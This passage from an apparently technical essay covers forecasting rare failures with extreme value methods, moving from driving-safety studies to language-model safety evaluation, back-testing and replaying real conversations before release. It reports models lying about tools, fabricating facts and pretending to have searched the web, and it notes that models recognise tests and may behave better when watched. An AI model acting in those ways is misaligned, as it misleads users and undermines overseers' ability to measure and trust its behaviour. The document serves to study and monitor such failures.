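Some researchers use several measures at once. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* fits a bivariate model, which describes the extremes of two measures and the dependence between them. This can help when one measure misses a danger that the other captures, but not when both rely on the same sensors and those sensors fail to detect an obstacle. The bivariate model also has more parameters to estimate from the same few extreme encounters.

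Other studies let the tail depend on the type of encounter. Nilsson and colleagues describe a second study of overtaking in which adding variables related to speed corrected for the speed bias of TTC. *Analyzing extreme muti-vehicle rear-end collision risks in adverse weather* uses regression trees to find the conditions that most affect the tail, with data from Norway on groups of three vehicles following one another. Splitting the data by type leaves fewer extremes for each fit. If 100 exceedances divide evenly among four types, the standard error of each estimate of ξ doubles. Nilsson and colleagues prefer to start with a measure that is comparable across situations.

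Neither approach would have fully solved the problem in the 100-car data. Fitting a separate tail to start-stop traffic requires usable near-crashes from such traffic, and the data contained none.

Perception failures need a separate estimate. Engineers can compare the vehicle's detections with those of a second sensor system, count the missed objects, and multiply the miss rate by the number of obstacles and the chance of hitting one. They can then add the result to the near-miss forecast, just as one would combine estimates for snowmelt and rainstorm floods. Åsljung points out that the second system must be dependable, since an object that both systems miss goes uncounted. Nilsson and colleagues see it as an advantage over human drivers that engineers can test many of an automated vehicle's possible faults individually.

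### Tests with automated systems

Nilsson and colleagues studied human drivers first, partly because crash records were available for them. Tests of automated systems have relied more on simulation and test tracks.

Åsljung simulated a fleet of cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, while other vehicles cut in front of them. A monitor fitted a tail distribution to the near-misses, used it to forecast the failure rate, and stopped the system if that rate was too high. It stopped unsafe versions much sooner than a monitor that relied on actual failures, which greatly reduced the risk to the fleet.

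In the same simulation, Åsljung compared the usual braking demand, which assumes that both vehicles will keep their current acceleration, with a version calculated afterwards from the vehicles' actual motion. The second version produced only a quarter as many failures, so the assumption made the cut-ins look more dangerous than they were. Anis and Zhou (2025) similarly warn that assuming constant speed and straight paths can bias near-miss measures such as TTC and PET, especially when vehicles turn.

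A measure can be good enough to rank encounters but not to extrapolate from them. Åsljung also estimated failure rates with subset simulation, which repeatedly selects the simulated encounters closest to failure and generates variations of them until some fail. All the measures tested gave estimates fairly close to the true failure rate. Subset simulation uses only the order of the encounters, whereas a tail fit also depends on the distances between their scores. However, subset simulation requires a simulator that can produce the failure, so its estimate is only as realistic as the simulated traffic.

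Morando's *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)* compared automated and manual driving on a test track, using the highest braking demand in each block. The estimated chance of a crash was extremely small, but higher with adaptive cruise control than with human drivers. The paper attributes this difference to unusually cautious human drivers, so the result may not hold in ordinary traffic. The comparison therefore depends on which human drivers were tested as well as on the tail fit.

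*A Novel Approach for the Safety Validation of Emergency Intervention Functions* (2024) uses extreme value estimation to forecast hazardous behavior by systems that actively intervene in driving, such as emergency functions. An unnecessary intervention could be hazardous, but a measure of closeness to the vehicle ahead might not detect it. A complete safety forecast would need a suitable measure for each kind of failure.

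### What carries over to language models

None of these driving studies tested language models, but some of the same problems arise. Like TTC, a proxy such as the first-token probability can be misleading, because it can be equal for two queries with different risks. The elicitation probability avoids this problem by definition.

However, elicitation probabilities have no equivalent of the crash level, below which an encounter does not end in a crash. Even a query with a low elicitation probability sometimes produces the behavior. Counting the queries expected to cross a fixed level would miss failures from queries below it, which the aggregate-risk forecast includes.

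A filter that blocks most of the riskiest queries could change the shape of the tail, much as drivers' evasive action does. A rare kind of input that the filter misses would be a hidden group, like obstacles a vehicle cannot detect. Checking some low-scoring answers would serve the same purpose as a reference sensor.

The driving results offer little support for very long extrapolations. The good match for braking demand came at a ratio of about 15. At a ratio of about 2,200, six of the twelve intersection forecasts were zero, and crash records showed that five of those six were wrong. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and forecasts for a billion is extrapolating at a ratio of a million, more than 400 times the ratio for the intersections.

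## Testing a forecast before and after release

Before release, a developer has no deployment records to check a forecast against. They can instead run a back-test by hiding most of a large query set, forecasting from the rest, and seeing how well the forecast matches the hidden part.

### Designing a back-test

Suppose a developer has scored 100,000 queries. A back-test takes five steps:

1. Fix the whole procedure in advance, including the score, the threshold rule, the tail family and the error measure.
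2. Draw 1,000 queries at random as the evaluation set and hide the other 99,000, keeping all queries from one source on the same side.
3. Fit the tail to the 1,000 scores and forecast the highest score for several deployment sizes.
4. Compare each forecast with the hidden scores.
5. Repeat with new random splits.

One hidden set is enough for step 4. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the j-th highest of N scores behaves like the highest of N/j scores. The highest hidden score therefore tests the forecast for 99,000 queries, and the tenth highest tests the forecast for 9,900. The tenth highest also varies less. On an exponential tail with scale σ, its standard deviation is 0.32σ, compared with 1.28σ for the highest.

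Repeating the split shows how much the forecast depends on which queries the developer happened to test. It adds little evidence about the outcome, because the riskiest query is in the hidden part 99% of the time, so 200 splits nearly always have the same maximum. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by using non-overlapping pairs of sets, but 100,000 queries are enough for only nine pairs of 1,000 evaluation and 10,000 deployment queries.

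### Measuring the error

Percentage errors are misleading when probabilities span many orders of magnitude. If the true probability is one in a million, a forecast of one in 10 million has an error of 90%, while a forecast of one in 100,000 has an error of 900%. An underestimate cannot be off by more than 100%, so choosing the method with the lowest average percentage error favors methods that forecast too low.

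The base-10 logarithm of forecast/actual is −1 when a forecast is ten times too low and +1 when it is ten times too high, so the two errors count equally. *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, written for models of the Earth's radiation belts, recommends the median of this log ratio as a measure of bias and a measure based on the median of its absolute value for accuracy. A developer needs both, because a method that is ten times too high half the time and ten times too low the other half can show zero bias.

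The developer should also report how often the forecast was too low and by how much. A method that is always ten times too high has the same accuracy score as one that is always ten times too low, but overestimates may delay a safe release, whereas underestimates may lead the developer to release a dangerous model.

### How many deployments a test needs

A single observed maximum is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If a developer correctly forecasts the score that one query in n exceeds, the highest of n scores will exceed it 63% of the time. If the forecast is so low that three queries in n exceed it on average, the highest score will exceed it 95% of the time. The maximum is therefore only 1.5 times as likely to exceed the bad forecast as the good one.

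Testing an upper bound requires many independent outcomes. A calibrated 95% bound on the highest score fails in 5% of deployments. To distinguish it from a bound that fails in 15%, the developer can count failures over many deployment sets, each with its own evaluation set, and reject the bound being tested if the count reaches a cut-off. The binomial distribution gives the probability of rejecting each kind of bound.

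| Independent deployment sets | Reject at | Chance of rejecting the calibrated bound | Chance of rejecting the bound that fails 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 failures | 1.6% | 35% |
| 52 | 6 failures | 4.5% | 81% |
| 100 | 10 failures | 2.8% | 94% |

The test needs at least 52 sets to reject the calibrated bound less than 5% of the time and the bad one more than 80% of the time. If each set pairs 1,000 evaluation queries with 10,000 deployment queries, that takes 572,000 queries. Raising the extrapolation ratio from 10 to 100 increases the total to about 5.3 million. A developer could reach 52 sets sooner by pooling several behaviors, but the test would then measure how well the bounds hold on average and could miss one behavior whose bound fails often.

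### Beyond the hidden set

A back-test checks the extrapolation only up to the size of the hidden set. In the example, it covers the two orders of magnitude from 1,000 queries to about 100,000. A forecast for a billion queries extrapolates over four more, which the test doesn't check. The developer would probably refit the tail to all 100,000 scores for the final forecast, so its extrapolation would start almost exactly where the back-test ended.

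Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluation set, because a realistic check would have required millions to billions of queries. In the test by Angell and colleagues, the deployment was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set.

A better error measure can't remove this limit. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that average forecast scores cannot separate distributions by their shape parameter ξ. Two distributions can differ completely in the far tail while their expected scores are almost equal. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) argues in response that the same objection applies to ordinary quantities such as the variance. If two models differ only in a fraction ε of cases, n observations cannot distinguish them when nε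 is small, as happens when the test set misses a hidden group. Forecasting further into the tail requires an assumption about how it continues.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has a model in service can test its successor on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI samples user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, after removing identifying information, and keeps each conversation up to that message. The new model then writes the next answer, and an AI grader checks it for known kinds of misbehavior. The forecast is the share of answers the grader flags. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on the new model's real traffic.

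The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehavior by GPT-5.4. Eleven involved disallowed or harmful content, and nine involved misaligned behavior such as lying about tools. The forecasts came from conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, and the outcomes came from about 700,000 real conversations in March 2026. The table gives six of the results as rates per 100,000 answers. Calculator hacking means using the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web.

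| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 series. The median doesn't show that the GPT-5.4 errors were mostly underestimates. Of the 20 forecasts, twelve were too low and seven were too high, and all five that missed by more than a factor of two were too low. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was about 21 times as common as forecast.

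To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from production had to come from the simulation and not from a change in what users asked. They calculate that a perfectly realistic simulation would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was generating the answers with different software from the live service, and they have since corrected this. A tail fitted to scores from the same replay would have had the same fault, and confidence intervals would not have revealed it.

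#### Comparison with ordinary evaluations

OpenAI's ordinary evaluations include "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. Failure rates on prompts selected this way are not forecasts of production rates, so Williams and colleagues converted them into forecasts using data from earlier models. Replay was more accurate in six of the nine categories they could compare. Over three releases, it also correctly predicted whether misbehavior would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for Challenging Prompts. Among the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Replay was right in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7.

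A harder baseline to beat assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. Replay beat it in 11 of 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay won 8, but that comparison favors replay because the no-change forecast is guaranteed to be wrong by at least that factor in those categories. A developer also can't know before release which categories those will be.

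The average score also gives little weight to rare behavior. Williams and colleagues used the binomial log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count is under the forecast. For a rare behavior, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is about 1.4 times the true rate, so it is 10,000 times smaller at one in a million than at one in 100. In the GPT-5.4 test, fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking largely determined the average. This score suits a test on common misbehavior, but a test of tail forecasts should use log ratios for each behavior. Williams and colleagues also report ratios. To avoid dividing by zero, they estimate each rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K cases in N answers.

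The study also shows why a developer should fix the procedure and data in advance. The researchers filed their forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones before looking at the outcomes. They later found that they had entered the earlier rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. That mistake made the no-change baseline look worse, and correcting it reversed the sign of the average difference.

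Another advantage of replay is that models are less likely to recognize it as a test than they are ordinary evaluations. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of replayed traffic as tests, close to the 5.4% for real traffic. It labeled at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of ordinary evaluations as tests. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a tail fitted to its test scores describes that better behavior.

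Outside researchers can use public conversations instead of production data. With WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. Agents are harder to replay because their tools can change files or send messages. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had the original session, the code and other records, an AI judge could not distinguish the resulting sessions from real ones.

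### When to count and when to fit a tail

If a behavior is common enough, a developer can estimate its rate by replaying conversations and counting cases, without fitting a tail. In 200,000 replayed conversations, a behavior with a rate of one in 20,000 produces about ten cases, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a factor of two. At a rate of one in 200,000, the expected number is one, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none. OpenAI gives one in 200,000 messages as the lower limit of its method.

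Finding a behavior that nobody has listed takes more cases. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would notice any new type of behavior that appeared at least ten times. After allowing for chance and for up to ten new types, they could rule out only types more common than about one in 35,000 conversations, even with a sample of 700,000.

Tail fitting is useful for behaviors too rare to measure by replaying conversations. A behavior that occurs once in 10 million messages would appear about 100 times in a billion, but 200,000 replayed conversations would have a 98% chance of missing it. The developer could sample several answers to each replayed conversation, estimate the probability that each conversation elicits the behavior, and fit the tail of those probabilities. The extrapolation ratio for a billion messages would then be 5,000, compared with a million for a test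 set of 1,000. Another option, which Williams and colleagues suggest, is to replay more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then correct for the uneven sampling.

### Updating the forecast from logs

After release, the developer can shorten the extrapolation by scoring logged queries. A forecast for a billion queries from 100,000 scores extrapolates by a factor of 10,000. Once the developer has scored 10 million logged queries, that factor falls to 100. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability so far and using the fitted line to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

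A refitted tail will usually match the logs it was fitted to, so the developer should test each forecast only on later queries. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) propose two checks in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. The first divides the number of observations above a high level by the number forecast, and the ratio should be close to 1. The second compares how far those observations exceed the level with the forecast distribution of excesses. They prove that the first check is enough for a single fixed forecast if the ratio approaches 1 as the level rises. Forecasts that change over time need both checks.

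Suppose the forecast is 20 exceedances in a month and the logs contain 34. If exceedances are independent, the probability of a count that high is about 0.3%. But if they arrive in clusters of ten, the standard deviation is 14 instead of 4.5, and 34 is unremarkable. The developer should therefore count clusters and compare that count with a forecast of the number of clusters.

Checking every day creates another problem. Thirty separate daily tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. A running product avoids this. If the forecast is one independent exceedance per day, start at 1 and, after a day with X exceedances, multiply by

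3^X · e^(−2)

This factor compares a rate of three per day with the forecast rate. If the true rate is no higher than forecast, the factor averages at most 1, so the product of these factors has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the true rate is three per day, the product typically reaches 20 within a few days.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes tests of this kind for financial risk forecasts. A bank is less likely to fail some of them if it reports a higher risk, much as the product above is less likely to reach 20 if the forecast is cautious. Tests of forecasts for the average size of extreme losses typically also need a forecast of a high quantile of the losses. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, develop tests that don't need this second forecast, including one for some cases where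 losses depend on earlier ones. The guarantees for these tests depend on assumptions about financial losses that chatbot logs may not meet.

### Deciding in advance when to withdraw a forecast

A developer who chooses the cut-off after seeing the logs can explain away almost any failure. Bank regulators set both the cut-offs and their consequences beforehand. Under the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a bank compares 250 daily results with a loss limit that losses are expected to exceed on 1% of days. Up to four exceedances put the bank's model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The multiplier that helps set the bank's required capital is 1.5 in the green zone, 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone, and 2 in the red zone.

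The Basel Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off works well. Rejecting every model with five or more exceedances would reject 10.8% of accurate models, yet accept 12.8% of models whose true exceedance rate is 3%.

The same rule works for a monthly check of a language model. If the forecast is two independent exceedances per month, the amber zone runs from five to eight and the red zone starts at nine. An amber result could require the developer to read the queries and refit the tail, and a red result could require it to withdraw the forecast and restrict the service until there is a new one. If the forecast for a severe failure is 0.01 cases over the whole deployment, one confirmed case should be enough to withdraw it. The developer should also withdraw the forecast if a failure is of a type missing from its list, because the fitted tail never described that type. It should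 do the same when there is a new model version or a new tool.

OpenAI reports that replay results have already informed its deployment decisions. Its GPT-5.5 system card also includes pre-release estimates made by replaying GPT-5.4 conversations, but these are counts, not tail forecasts. Jones and colleagues report experiments rather than release decisions, as do Schwarzer and Niekum. There appears to be no well-known public case of a developer basing a release on a fitted tail, though companies may use such forecasts internally without publishing them.
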